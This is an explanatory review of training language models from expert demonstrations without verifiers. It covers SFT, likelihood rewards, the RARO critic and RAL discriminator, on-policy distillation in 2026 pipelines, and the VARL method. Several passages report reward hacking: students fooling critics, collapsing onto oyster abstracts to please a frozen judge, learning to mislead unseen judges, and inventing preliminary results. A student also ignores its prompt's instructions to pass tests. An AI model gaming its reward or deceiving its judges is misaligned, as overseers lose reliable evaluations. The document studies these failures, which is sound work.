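In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues used SFT to train a model with 0.6 billion weights on 20,000 products of four-digit numbers. It got only 0.5% of new products right, because it had to write the first digit of each answer before any working, and that digit can depend on the smaller parts of the calculation. For example, 4,827 × 6,319 = 30,501,813. The largest part, 4,827 × 6,000, comes to 28,962,000, and adding the smaller parts changes the first digit from 2 to 3.

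SFT on bare answers can also suppress reasoning that the student already does. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, trained two 3B models this way on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell from 17.1% to 14.4% for a Llama model and from 21.2% to 18.3% for a Qwen model. Reinforcement learning with a verifier, which let the models write out their working, raised accuracy to 42.7% and 55.9% respectively.

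In principle, the student could learn to make the expert's answer likely after reasoning of its own. If $x$ is the question, $y^*$ the expert's answer and $z$ a possible piece of reasoning, the probability of that answer is

$$\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

The sum covers everything the student might write before answering. With only two plausible choices for each of 2,000 tokens, it would have about $10^{602}$ terms, too many to compute. The student instead has to generate some reasoning of its own, and the trainer scores the result.

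One way to add reasoning to expert answers is to show the model each answer, have it write reasoning that leads there, and use SFT on both. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov tested this in *Escaping the Verifier* on Countdown puzzles with a target of 24. The student scored 12.5%, compared with 40.7% after SFT on the answers alone. A model that can already see the solution 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) only has to confirm that it makes 24, so its explanation probably doesn't show how to search for a solution. On hard mathematics problems, *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) found that training on explanations written this way made the student worse than it was before training.

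### Rewarding reasoning that makes the expert's answer likely

A trainer can score the student's reasoning by measuring how probable the expert's answer is after it. Suppose the expert's answer is 24. If the student would give 24 a probability of 0.6 after one piece of reasoning and 0.1 after another, reinforcement learning makes the first piece of reasoning more likely. The student doesn't have to write an answer, because the trainer can read the probability directly.

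*Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou et al., 2026) uses this probability as the reward. It equals the average score that a verifier accepting only the expert's exact answer would give the student. Zhou and colleagues report that this method matches or beats training with a verifier on mathematics and several tests of general knowledge.

The probability of a long answer is too small to be a useful reward, because it is the product of the tokens' probabilities. If a 300-token proof has an average probability of 0.50 per token after one piece of reasoning and 0.52 after another, the two rewards are about $10^{-90}$ and $10^{-85}$. Both are effectively zero, but their natural logarithms, −208 and −196, differ enough to learn from. *RLPR* (2025) avoids the problem by averaging the token probabilities instead of multiplying them.

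Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards on the same 3B models. On MATH, the probability and its logarithm both did slightly better than a verifier when the model always chose its most likely next token. On long mathematical proofs, they measured how well each student predicted the expert's text, using perplexity, where lower is better. These are the results for the Llama model:

| Training | Perplexity | Length of reasoning (tokens) |
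|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 |
| SFT on bare answers | 3.04 | 5 |
| Probability of the expert's answer | 3.62 | 470 |
| Logarithm of that probability | 3.04 | 9 |

The student learned nothing from the probability reward. Using the logarithm of the probability as the reward worked as well as SFT, but only because the student stopped reasoning and in effect became an SFT model. At the start of training, shorter reasoning tended to go with higher rewards, so reinforcement learning eliminated the reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues preserved it by penalising short reasoning or by training the student with SFT first, but these students did no better than SFT, and sometimes worse.

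This limit may not be permanent. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that a related method overtook SFT on long answers after about ten times as much training, and *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains over SFT without a verifier. Perplexity is also a harsh test of reasoning, because a student could learn to write better proofs that are less like the expert's.

A deeper problem is that if the expert wrote 8 × 3 × (2 − 1), reasoning that leads to 8 × 3 / (2 − 1) may score badly even though it's also correct. Joshi and colleagues found a similar weakness in maximum likelihood when questions have many correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026) reduce the scoring problem by letting the student write its own answer, then measuring how likely the model is to produce the expert's answer after seeing the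 student's. An answer of 0.5 should then score well when the expert wrote 1/2. It's less clear that this would help when two correct answers have little in common.

### A critic that can call a tie

A discriminator can give credit to any answer that seems as good as the expert's. Cai and colleagues call theirs a critic, and their method, released in November 2025, is RARO. The same language model plays both the student and the critic:

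1. The student writes reasoning and an answer, 16 times for each question.
2. The critic sees the expert's answer and one of the student's, but not the student's reasoning. After some reasoning of its own, it picks the one it thinks is the expert's or calls a tie.
3. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the student's.
4. The student earns 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
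5. GRPO updates the model on both roles at once.

These are the rewards for the mathematics tasks. When the critic's chance of choosing correctly is below 55%, it earns more on average by calling a tie. If both answers are $y = x$, for instance, a guess earns it 0.5 on average and a tie earns 0.55. The student then gets 0.6 every time, instead of 0 or 1 at random. Half of the critic's comparisons use the student's earlier answers, so that the critic can still detect tricks the student used before.

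Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, on a varied set of mathematics problems called DeepMath, and on writing poems from a short description. The poetry experts were human poets, and the score is the share of poems that GPT-5 preferred to the human one. All figures are percentages:

| Task | Student | Before | SFT | Likelihood reward | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 2.2 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
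| DeepMath | 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath | 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath | 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry | 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 25.0 | – |

On Countdown, RARO achieved 94% of the improvement that a verifier gave. On DeepMath it achieved 55–60%, with no sign that the gap closes for larger student models. This difference makes sense because checking a Countdown answer takes a line of arithmetic, while checking a DeepMath answer can mean solving the problem again.

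The RARO student did learn to search. In one example, it tried 19 wrong combinations of the numbers 19, 11, 48 and 6 before finding 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). It repeated some attempts and called 36 "too low", but it recognised the right answer. Its accuracy rose from 33.1% with a reasoning limit of 256 tokens to 61.3% with 4,096. The SFT student stayed at 40.7% throughout, so it was more accurate than the RARO student at the 256-token limit.

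The critic can also be used after training to choose among the student's solutions. When the 7B student generated 16 solutions to each DeepMath problem and the critic selected one through a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time with the 1.5B student on DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for student and critic | 39.4% |
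| No ties | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic doesn't reason first | 35.9% |
| No earlier answers in the critic's training | 35.4% |

The last two changes eliminated the gain over SFT. A critic that didn't reason rated every comparison a tie, so every answer earned the same reward and the student had no signal to learn from. Without the earlier answers, the student cycled through ways of fooling the critic, and training eventually collapsed. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the first two differences could be due to chance.

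Each RARO update took 15–32% longer than an update with a verifier, and RARO needed more updates because the critic has to learn too. Training was less stable on poetry, where the rewards for both roles oscillated. This may be partly because the critic received only 0.5 for a tie on poetry, no more than it would average by guessing at random.

### A separate discriminator, and a bigger one

RAL, which Bou and colleagues introduced in October 2026, is simpler in most respects. Its discriminator is a separate model that takes one answer at a time and outputs a single token, A for the expert or B for the student. The student's only reward is the probability the discriminator assigns to A, or zero if the answer is in the wrong format.

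This discriminator doesn't reason or compare answers, although RARO got much worse without either. RAL's design may make up for that in two ways. Its discriminator outputs a probability, which carries more information than a verdict and leaves no option to call a tie. The discriminator can also be much larger than the student.

The probability matters most on hard questions. Suppose the student makes four attempts at a product and gets all four wrong. A verifier gives each of them 0, so every GRPO advantage is zero. The discriminator might give them 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The mean is then 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.158, which gives these advantages:

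| Attempt | Verifier's reward | Advantage | Discriminator's reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.26 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.63 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.26 |

Training now makes the fourth attempt more likely, even though it's wrong. This helps if the discriminator gave it 0.5 because only one digit was off, but hurts if the score reflects something irrelevant. In Bou and colleagues' experiments, answers with higher scores tended to be closer to the correct one, and this tendency was stronger with larger discriminators.

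RAL uses an update gate to stop the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the student. After a warm-up period, the trainer skips the discriminator's update whenever its recent accuracy is above a threshold, 75% on most tasks. After 50 skips in a row, the trainer updates it anyway. For the hardest task, Bou and colleagues added a replay buffer of the student's earlier answers and scored the student with a slowly changing average of the discriminator's weights.

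They tested RAL on three tasks with verifiers, which they kept out of the reward. One was multiplication. In Countdown-Code, the student solves a Countdown puzzle by editing a small Python file. In the chemistry task, it reads a molecule in SMILES notation and gives the formula, so that CCO, which is ethanol, becomes C₂H₆O. The figures are percentages, with margins of error of up to about 3 points:

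| Task | Student | SFT | Verifier | RAL, discriminator of the student's size | RAL, larger discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.6B | 0.5 | 93.8 | 86.1 | 94.9 (4B) |
| Countdown-Code | 1.7B | 44.9 | 85.8 | 71.8 | 87.8 (32B) |
| Molecular formulas | 8B | 94.5 | 67.9 | 77.3 | 81.6 (32B) |

The Countdown-Code figures are average rewards, and a readable but wrong solution gets 0.2. If every submission was readable, an average of 87.8 means about 85% were correct.

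With a large enough discriminator, RAL matched the verifier on the first two tasks and beat it on the third. But Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than the other methods, so it may not be better given the same computing power. They suggest that RAL did well on the chemistry task because the student started with low accuracy there, so groups in which every attempt failed would have been common.

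SFT was still the best method for the chemistry task, by 13 points, and the model it trained answered without any reasoning. Finding a formula mostly means counting atoms, and a model can evidently learn to do that without writing out the steps. SFT is therefore worth trying before training two models against each other, even when the demonstrations contain no reasoning.

Discriminator size made a large difference on Countdown-Code. Smaller discriminators stopped helping or made the student worse as training went on. The 14B discriminator came close to the verifier, and the 32B one, about 19 times the size of the student, overtook the verifier after 4,000 updates. A larger discriminator adds compute only during training, but if it has to be much larger than its student, it's unclear where a discriminator for the largest models would come from.

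### How much a verifier still contributed

The tests with known answers still used verifiers in some steps. GPT-5 wrote the expert answers for RARO's Countdown puzzles, and Cai and colleagues dropped the puzzles it couldn't solve. Bou and colleagues kept only the GPT-5.5 solutions that passed an automatic check. Both groups also used accuracy on held-out questions to choose which version of each student to report.

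The prompts also revealed part of the task. RARO's critic had to decide which of two mathematics answers was "correct", and RAL's discriminator was given the rules of Countdown. These models could therefore use arithmetic they had already learned instead of inferring the experts' goal from the examples alone. Describing the task is reasonable in practice, since a trainer usually knows what it is, but it makes the results weaker evidence that a discriminator can discover an unknown standard.

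For short answers, a much simpler reward also works fairly well. In *SoftmaxGRPO*, Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 1.5B student for how closely the text of its answer resembled the expert's, without using a critic. The student scored 45.1% on Countdown and 38.5% on DeepMath with ordinary GRPO, and 48.4% and 39.7% with their own variant of GRPO. RARO scored 54.4% and 41.3%. Its critic therefore helps on Countdown, where correct answers can look different, but perhaps very little for a small student on DeepMath, where they mostly look the same.

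### What it proves to fool a judge

When a question has only one correct answer, a student whose answers are indistinguishable from a reliable expert's must be answering correctly. In Countdown, however, a correct solution may differ from the expert's, and RAL's discriminator could still tell the two apart at the end of training. In open-ended writing, a text could be indistinguishable from an expert's and still be false. Successful imitation is therefore better evidence of correctness on tasks with verifiers than on tasks without them, where a method like this is most needed.

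The poetry results show the difficulty. RARO raised the 1.5B student's average score, as graded by GPT-5, from 35.0 to 67.8 out of 100. Hernandez and colleagues reached 68.0 with their text-similarity reward. The two groups may have used different judges, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Still, either resemblance to a human poem is a surprisingly good guide to quality, or these scores partly measure resemblance. The 7B student's 25% win rate with RARO is more informative because GPT-5 compared each poem directly with a human one, but the result still depends on GPT-5's judgement.

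A judge that doesn't change during training is a particularly poor source of reward. Bou and colleagues asked an 8B student to write a plausible abstract for a research paper, without naming a subject. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 set the reward by comparing each of the student's abstracts with a real one. The real abstracts were all biomedical, and Haiku had been told so. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of the student's 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, which a separate check didn't count as biomedical.

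RAL's own discriminator, which kept learning, led the student to write almost entirely biomedical abstracts on varied topics, although no prompt mentioned the subject. If the student had settled on oysters, the discriminator would soon have learned that an abstract about oysters was probably the student's. The two runs also differed in other ways. For example, Haiku gave only a yes or no, while the discriminator gave a probability. But GAD's frozen discriminator failed similarly, by rewarding longer and longer answers.

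Doing well with several judges doesn't rule this out. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that a student trained against one fixed judge could learn to mislead judges in a way that also worked on stronger models it had never trained against.

For the most realistic test, Bou and colleagues gave a 32B student the titles of grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health and had it write the abstracts. The discriminator had 235 billion weights. Evaluators then saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and had to pick out the generated one. The figures show how often they got it wrong, so 50% would mean they were guessing:

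| Writer | People with or studying for a biomedical PhD | Average of five language models |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| Student before training | 44% | At most 4% |
| SFT | Not tested | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The people couldn't tell RAL's abstracts from real ones. But they had also struggled with the untrained student's, and the rise from 44% to 55% isn't conclusive given a margin of error of about 9 points. The language models' results are better evidence that training worked, because the models had almost always spotted the untrained student's abstracts. They still identified RAL's about two thirds of the time, so the people had missed some differences, and passing this test with one evaluator doesn't rule out differences that another could find.

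An abstract could get a perfect score and still make false claims. One that fooled all five models and most of the people describes a nanomedicine for kidney injury and states that preliminary studies had shown it working in mice. The student was given only a title and had done no studies. Real proposals often report preliminary results, so an abstract without any would look less like an expert's, and the reward therefore favours inventing them. The discriminator can't penalise this, because nothing in the text shows whether the experiment took place. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the student and the discriminator, which would at least let the discriminator detect abstracts that contradict those results.

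### From answers to patches

Cai et al. and Bou et al. tested only single answers, but a developer's accepted patch is also an expert answer. An agent could explore the date library in its own way, and a discriminator could compare only the agent's final patch with the developer's. The agent could then use slow methods that suit it, such as adding print statements, because they wouldn't be part of the comparison. The discriminator would also have fewer clues for recognising the agent than one that is given all fifty turns.

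The agent would still get only one score for the whole run, and the discriminator would have to judge whether an unfamiliar patch works, which is much harder than checking that an expression equals 24. The approach would be most useful for the many repositories that have accepted patches but few tests. In those repositories, a patch that only looks like a developer's could score as high as one that fixes the bug.

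## How are these methods used after supervised fine-tuning?

Developers usually start with SFT and then use reinforcement learning. Many now add on-policy distillation, mostly as a last step that combines several trained models into one. Inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation are still research methods. Their most promising use so far is alongside a verifier, where a discriminator has discouraged a model from cheating on its tests.

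### What developers say they do

Eight technical reports from 2026 describe the order of their models' training stages: *GLM-5*, *DeepSeek-V4*, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, *Beam Model Technical Report*, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, *Rufus-Air* and *Limite 1B*. Several of the developers train specialists, versions of a model that each focus on one field, such as coding.

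| Report | Order of stages |
|---|---|
| *GLM-5* | SFT, several stages of reinforcement learning, then on-policy distillation from its own earlier checkpoints |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Specialists trained by SFT and reinforcement learning, then on-policy distillation from more than ten of them |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | SFT, reinforcement learning, then two rounds of on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists |
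| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | SFT, reinforcement learning, then on-policy distillation from twelve specialists |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Two experts trained by short SFT and reinforcement learning, then on-policy distillation from both |
| *Muse Glimmer 30B* | SFT, on-policy distillation from a larger model, then reinforcement learning |
| *Rufus-Air* | SFT, then several stages of reinforcement learning |
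| *Limite 1B* | Distillation on an expert's solutions, then short rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning |

All eight models start with SFT or something close to it. Limite 1B, for example, first learns to predict an expert's solutions, using the probabilities of the expert's 32 most likely tokens at each position. Six use on-policy distillation, but only Muse Glimmer uses it between SFT and reinforcement learning. Its expert is Muse Spark, a larger Meta model. Meta found that including this stage consistently led to better results after reinforcement learning than skipping it.

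The other five use distillation last. NVIDIA trains the specialists separately because reinforcement learning on every field at once leaves too few examples from each field in a batch. The student then attempts tasks from all the fields, and the relevant specialist scores its tokens. The student needs only one attempt per prompt, compared with 16 in the reinforcement learning stage, because the score no longer comes from comparing attempts.

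DeepSeek entirely replaced a mixed reinforcement learning stage with distillation. The student model learns to match the specialist model's probabilities for every possible next token. Scoring only the token the student wrote takes fewer computing resources, but DeepSeek says it gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable. In GLM-5, distillation restores skills the model lost during earlier training stages. Thinking Machines Lab similarly used it to restore instruction following.

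It's unclear how much of this benefit depends on training on-policy. Nemotron's specialists are versions of the same model as the student, so the student can represent each of them. Zhang and colleagues found that, on single answers, SFT copied experts the student can represent just as well. That might not hold for long agent runs, or when the student has to match ten experts at once. DeepSeek compares distillation with merging the specialists' weights and with mixed reinforcement learning, but not with SFT on the specialists' outputs.

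Rufus-Air does not use on-policy distillation. Its developers ordered the reinforcement learning stages mainly by how easily a model can game the reward, with mathematics and coding early and human preferences last. They say this order worked, but that they haven't shown it is the best.

Zhang and colleagues write that industrial pipelines have adopted on-policy distillation, while IRL algorithms are uncommon in language model post-training. The eight reports support both statements. None of the pipelines they outline includes a stage that infers a reward from demonstrations or trains against a discriminator. But the statement about IRL depends on a narrow definition, because Muse Glimmer and Rufus-Air both use rewards learned from human preferences, which Sun and van der Schaar would count as IRL. Most of the reports also come from developers who release their models' weights, and companies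 with closed models disclose less about training.

Developers who own their expert models may have little need for a discriminator, since they can get the score it estimates directly from the expert's probabilities. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (Qiao, He and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes a method, PRISM, that uses a discriminator in an adversarial stage between SFT and reinforcement learning, for models that handle images as well as text.

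### Why SFT comes first

After SFT, GRPO has more groups of attempts to learn from, because more groups contain both successes and failures. With eight attempts at each bug, raising an agent's success rate from 1% to 20% raises the share of such groups from 8% to 83%. At a success rate of 95%, the share falls to 34%.

SFT also teaches the student to write tool calls that its scaffold can run. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a short SFT stage that sets the formats for answers and tool calls and introduces some reasoning habits. Large-scale reinforcement learning then develops the model's abilities.

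Cloning isn't the only way to prepare a student, however. Qiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 100 steps and compared different uses of the first 40, with Qwen3-32B as the expert. In their own method, the student acts and learns to predict the expert's most likely next token in the histories it reaches. This is closer to DAgger than to distillation with reverse KL. They tested the students on unfamiliar tasks in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments:

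| First 40 steps | Last 60 steps | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (two versions) | Reinforcement learning | 76.5 and 86.6 | 59.6 and 61.2 |
| SFT | Reinforcement learning | 80.3 | 61.9 |
| SFT with rejection sampling | Reinforcement learning | 87.8 | 63.6 |
| On-policy imitation | Reinforcement learning | 96.7 | 68.2 |
| On-policy imitation | On-policy imitation | 53.5 | 55.2 |

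SFT made little consistent difference here. Qwen3-4B had already been through its developer's post-training, so it could presumably solve some of these tasks from the start. On-policy imitation prepared the student much better, although a student trained only this way scored just 53.5 on ALFWorld. A short period of imitation can therefore be useful even if it leaves the student far below its final level.

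Qiao and colleagues also prove a link between imitation and early success. If the reverse KL between student and expert, added up over a whole run, is at most $\varepsilon$, their success rates satisfy

$$|p_{\text{student}} - p_{\text{expert}}| \le \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

If the expert succeeds 60% of the time and $\varepsilon$ is 0.08, the student must succeed at least 40% of the time. But in a run of 5,000 tokens, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.08 allows an average divergence of only 0.000016 per token. A real student is unlikely to match its expert that closely, so the result helps explain why imitation should help, but we probably can't use it to predict by how much.

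### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning seems to improve an agent mostly after something has gone wrong. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO by putting both versions in the same state and scoring their next actions, on a multi-turn coding task and on FrozenLake, a small grid puzzle. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of the coding states and 42.8% of the FrozenLake states.

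Zhu and colleagues then inserted a wrong action just before the state. The trained model made the better choice in 67.3% of cases for coding and 65.7% for FrozenLake. It also finished more of the tasks from there, 38.5% against 22.9% for coding and 51.3% against 38.6% for FrozenLake. An expert's own runs rarely contain situations that follow a mistake, so reinforcement learning can make up for some of what cloning misses.

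The gains depend on having enough turns. When Zhu and colleagues limited the number of turns, the trained model's advantage shrank, and on some tasks the original model did better. Varying the turn limit during training reduced this problem. An agent that makes more bad moves but recovers from them is also a poor choice where a mistake can't be undone, as with a payment or a deleted database.

### Cloning that leaves room to explore

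If reinforcement learning will follow, the student also needs to keep trying different actions. For example, if the demonstrations reach a certain state twice and the expert runs the failing test both times, a student that clones them perfectly will always run the test there. If searching the code would work better, reinforcement learning can't discover this, because the student never searches in that state.

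In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) train the student to imitate what the expert might plausibly do, given the limited data. They treat every possible expert policy as equally likely, then update on the demonstrations. In the simplest case, this amounts to adding one imaginary example of each action. Suppose there are three possible actions and both demonstrations show the expert running the test. Running the test then gets a probability of 60%, while searching the code and deleting the test get 20% each. After 100 demonstrations of running the test and 100 of searching, deleting the test gets only 0.5%. The policy therefore starts out broad and approaches ordinary cloning as demonstrations accumulate.

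They measure this breadth by the largest $\gamma$ for which

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) \ge \gamma\, \pi_e(a \mid s)$$

holds for every state and action. Finding one of the expert's actions may take the student up to $1/\gamma$ times as many attempts as it takes the expert. If the expert really searches the code 49.5% of the time, a student that searches 20% of the time has $\gamma \approx 0.4$ and needs about 2.5 times as many attempts. For the ordinary clone, $\gamma$ is zero.

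Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that ordinary cloning can make it impossible for later reinforcement learning to match the expert. With fewer than $1/(20\varepsilon)$ demonstrations (50 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$), there are problems where, at least half the time, no policy limited to the clone's actions gets within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's reward. Their alternative covers the expert's actions and, according to their theory, performs no worse than the clone before reinforcement learning begins.

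The experiments all involved controlling simulated or real robots, so the evidence for language models is indirect. A language model never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can be so low that the student would never try the action. Treating every policy as equally likely also makes little sense for a model that already tends not to delete tests. The model's own probabilities before SFT would probably be a better starting point.

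The underlying concern does apply to language models. Wagenmaker and colleagues cite several studies in which a low SFT loss did not predict good results after further training, and was sometimes associated with worse results because the model had become overconfident. Developers already take simple precautions. For example, Meta trained Muse Glimmer for only about one pass over each SFT dataset, partly to keep its outputs varied.

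### When reinforcement learning breaks tool use

Reinforcement learning can also destroy an agent's ability to call tools. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 300 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark in which an agent uses several tools over a conversation. With reinforcement learning alone, their success rate fell almost to zero.

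A few special tokens caused this. A model writes one marker to open a tool call and another to end its turn. As training went on, these markers began to appear within ordinary replies. Eventually, the model only opened a tool call and ended its turn, with nothing in between.

Hao and colleagues tried several ways of using correct examples to prevent this. These are the average success rates on BFCL:

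| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| SFT | 16.8% | 20.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 17.3% | 0.0% |
| Correct runs mixed into the GRPO groups | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Hints during practice | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Reinforcement learning alternating with SFT on failed tasks | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| The same, plus written reflections on the student's runs | 25.8% | 19.5% |

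Only the methods that alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning worked for both models. When every attempt at a task failed, these methods added the correct solution to the next round of SFT. Running SFT only once, before reinforcement learning, delayed the collapse of Qwen3-1.7B but did not prevent it. Before collapsing, the model did substantially better than it did with reinforcement learning alone, so stopping early could have preserved a better model than the final score of zero suggests.

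Mixing correct runs directly into the groups failed, perhaps because the student would rarely have produced them. Hao and colleagues saw the student's policy change much faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning. They deliberately left out the correction that another method, LUFFY, applies to such runs, so the result doesn't rule out versions that include it.

The collapsed models could still use tools. On ACEBench, which has unfamiliar tools and its own format for calling them, the 1.5B model scored 24.8% after reinforcement learning alone, close to its 26.0% before training, while the SFT model scored zero. When Hao and colleagues converted the benchmark to the training format, the SFT model scored 24.1% and the reinforcement learning model scored zero. Alternating the two methods gave 8.8% in ACEBench's own format, or 12.0% with reflections. SFT had therefore tied the student to one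 tool-call format, and alternating only partly avoided this. A developer could presumably reduce the problem by using several formats in the demonstrations.

*Limite 1B* describes a similar remedy in a complete training pipeline. Continued reinforcement learning became unstable, so its developers switched between SFT and reinforcement learning. They attribute the instability to a high learning rate and to training on attempts from older versions of the model.

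### Keeping the expert's runs during reinforcement learning

Alternating still treats the expert's runs as text to copy. PACT, which Du, Luo and colleagues (2026) designed for agents that use tools over several turns, also uses them as extra context:

1. The student attempts each task eight times without seeing the expert's run, and the rewards give each attempt its advantages.
2. The trainer puts the expert's run, minus its final answer, into the prompt and recalculates the probabilities of the student's tokens. The update raises or lowers these probabilities according to the advantages.
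3. A small SFT loss trains the student on the expert's tool calls and the start of its reasoning. The reasoning part gets shorter during training, and the weight on the tool calls falls.
4. For a random 40% of tasks, the trainer skips steps 2 and 3 and uses ordinary reinforcement learning.

The students were Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and most of the expert runs came from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. These are average scores over three tool-use benchmarks:

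| Training | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 25.9 |
| SFT | 16.4 | 22.7 |
| GRPO | 17.2 | 26.9 |
| MatchTIR | 21.0 | 32.7 |
| SFT, then MatchTIR | 20.3 | 32.6 |
| PACT | 23.1 | 35.8 |

MatchTIR is reinforcement learning that gives separate credit to each tool call. PACT uses the same kind of advantages, so its lead of two to three points over MatchTIR is a fair measure of what the expert's runs added. Using those runs for SFT beforehand added nothing, and SFT alone left both student models worse than before training.

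Step 2 is strange because it trains the student in a situation that never arises in use. Du and colleagues include the ordinary tasks in step 4 so that the student doesn't come to rely on the extra context. But step 2 does seem to matter. With the 4B student and without step 4, ordinary reinforcement learning scored 31.6 on one benchmark, and adding the SFT loss lowered this to 30.2. Adding the expert's run to the context as well raised the score to 33.2. When they removed the expert's reasoning from that context, the score fell to 26.1, well below the result with no expert run. Because the effect of step 2 depends this much on the details, it needs testing on larger models.

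A simpler approach is to reward the student for matching the expert one step at a time. Supervised Reinforcement Learning, a method from 2025, splits the expert's run into single actions. The student gets the history before one of these actions, reasons in its own way, and proposes the next action. The reward is based on how closely the text of that action resembles the expert's. If the expert ran one test file and the student runs the whole test folder, the student still gets partial credit. A group of attempts can therefore receive usefully different rewards even when none of them would have fixed the bug.

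Unlike SFT, this lets the student reason differently from the expert. But the student still practises only in the expert's states, so it doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes. A good action that looks different from the expert's also scores badly, as with other rewards based on matching a reference.

In production, NVIDIA trained several of Nemotron's specialists with a related method, PivotRL, which runs reinforcement learning on single steps taken from expert trajectories. The software specialist went through supervised fine-tuning, then PivotRL, and finally reinforcement learning on complete repairs of up to 200 turns. This last stage can train the model on states that the single steps leave out.

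### Learning from consequences without a reward

An agent can learn from the results of its actions even when the environment gives no reward. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* has the agent try other actions in states from the expert's runs and records what happens. It uses these records in either of two ways.

In the first, the student learns to predict what the environment returns after each action. Ordinary SFT masks those tokens. A coding agent trained this way would learn, for example, which error appears after it imports a module that doesn't exist.

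In the second, the student sees the results of its own actions next to the result of the expert's action and explains in writing why the expert's action was better. SFT then trains the student on the explanation followed by the expert's action. This adds information that demonstrations leave out about how the alternatives would have turned out. But the method assumes that the expert's action was better. If the student's alternative was just as good, the student learns a made-up reason for avoiding it.

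Both versions improved on plain cloning across eight environments. They also gave reinforcement learning a better starting point in environments that had a reward. The student still starts each trial from a state that the expert reached, so its training covers the immediate results of a mistake but includes little practice at recovering twenty turns later.

### A verifier and a discriminator together

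Most adversarial methods for language models use a discriminator because they have no verifier. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use both. A verifier can check that a patch passes the tests, but can't tell whether a developer would want to maintain it. Their method, VARL, multiplies the two scores:

$$R = V \times D$$

$V$ is 1 if the output passes the verifier and 0 if it fails. $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output came from the demonstrations. A failing output gets zero reward however closely it resembles the expert's, so the discriminator only needs to train on outputs that pass. Damani and colleagues use $D$ because it stays between 0 and 1. With a negative reward such as $\log D$, passing outputs would score lower than failing ones.

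The first test of VARL was fixing bugs in competition programs, with 22,000 human fixes as demonstrations and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. The discriminator received the fixed program but none of the student's reasoning. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as reinforcement learning with the verifier alone. The student trained with the verifier alone learned to rewrite programs from scratch, against the instructions in its prompt, while VARL's edits were about as small as the human ones. Edit size is only a rough measure of quality, but a small patch is easier to review.

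Training on the discriminator's score alone produced small edits but didn't improve accuracy. This is discouraging for training agents on accepted patches without tests. However, the discriminator started as a copy of the student, and a larger one might have recognised more of the broken fixes.

The second task was writing stories, with a language model as the judge in place of a verifier. VARL raised the student's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, according to GPT-5.5, which wasn't the judge used in training. Training on the judge's verdict alone did slightly better, but it made the stories much more alike. More than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories. In this task, the discriminator received only a summary of each story's plot, style and tone. When it received the full text, it relied on length, and the student's stories alternately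 grew longer and shorter during training.

### How VARL reduced cheating

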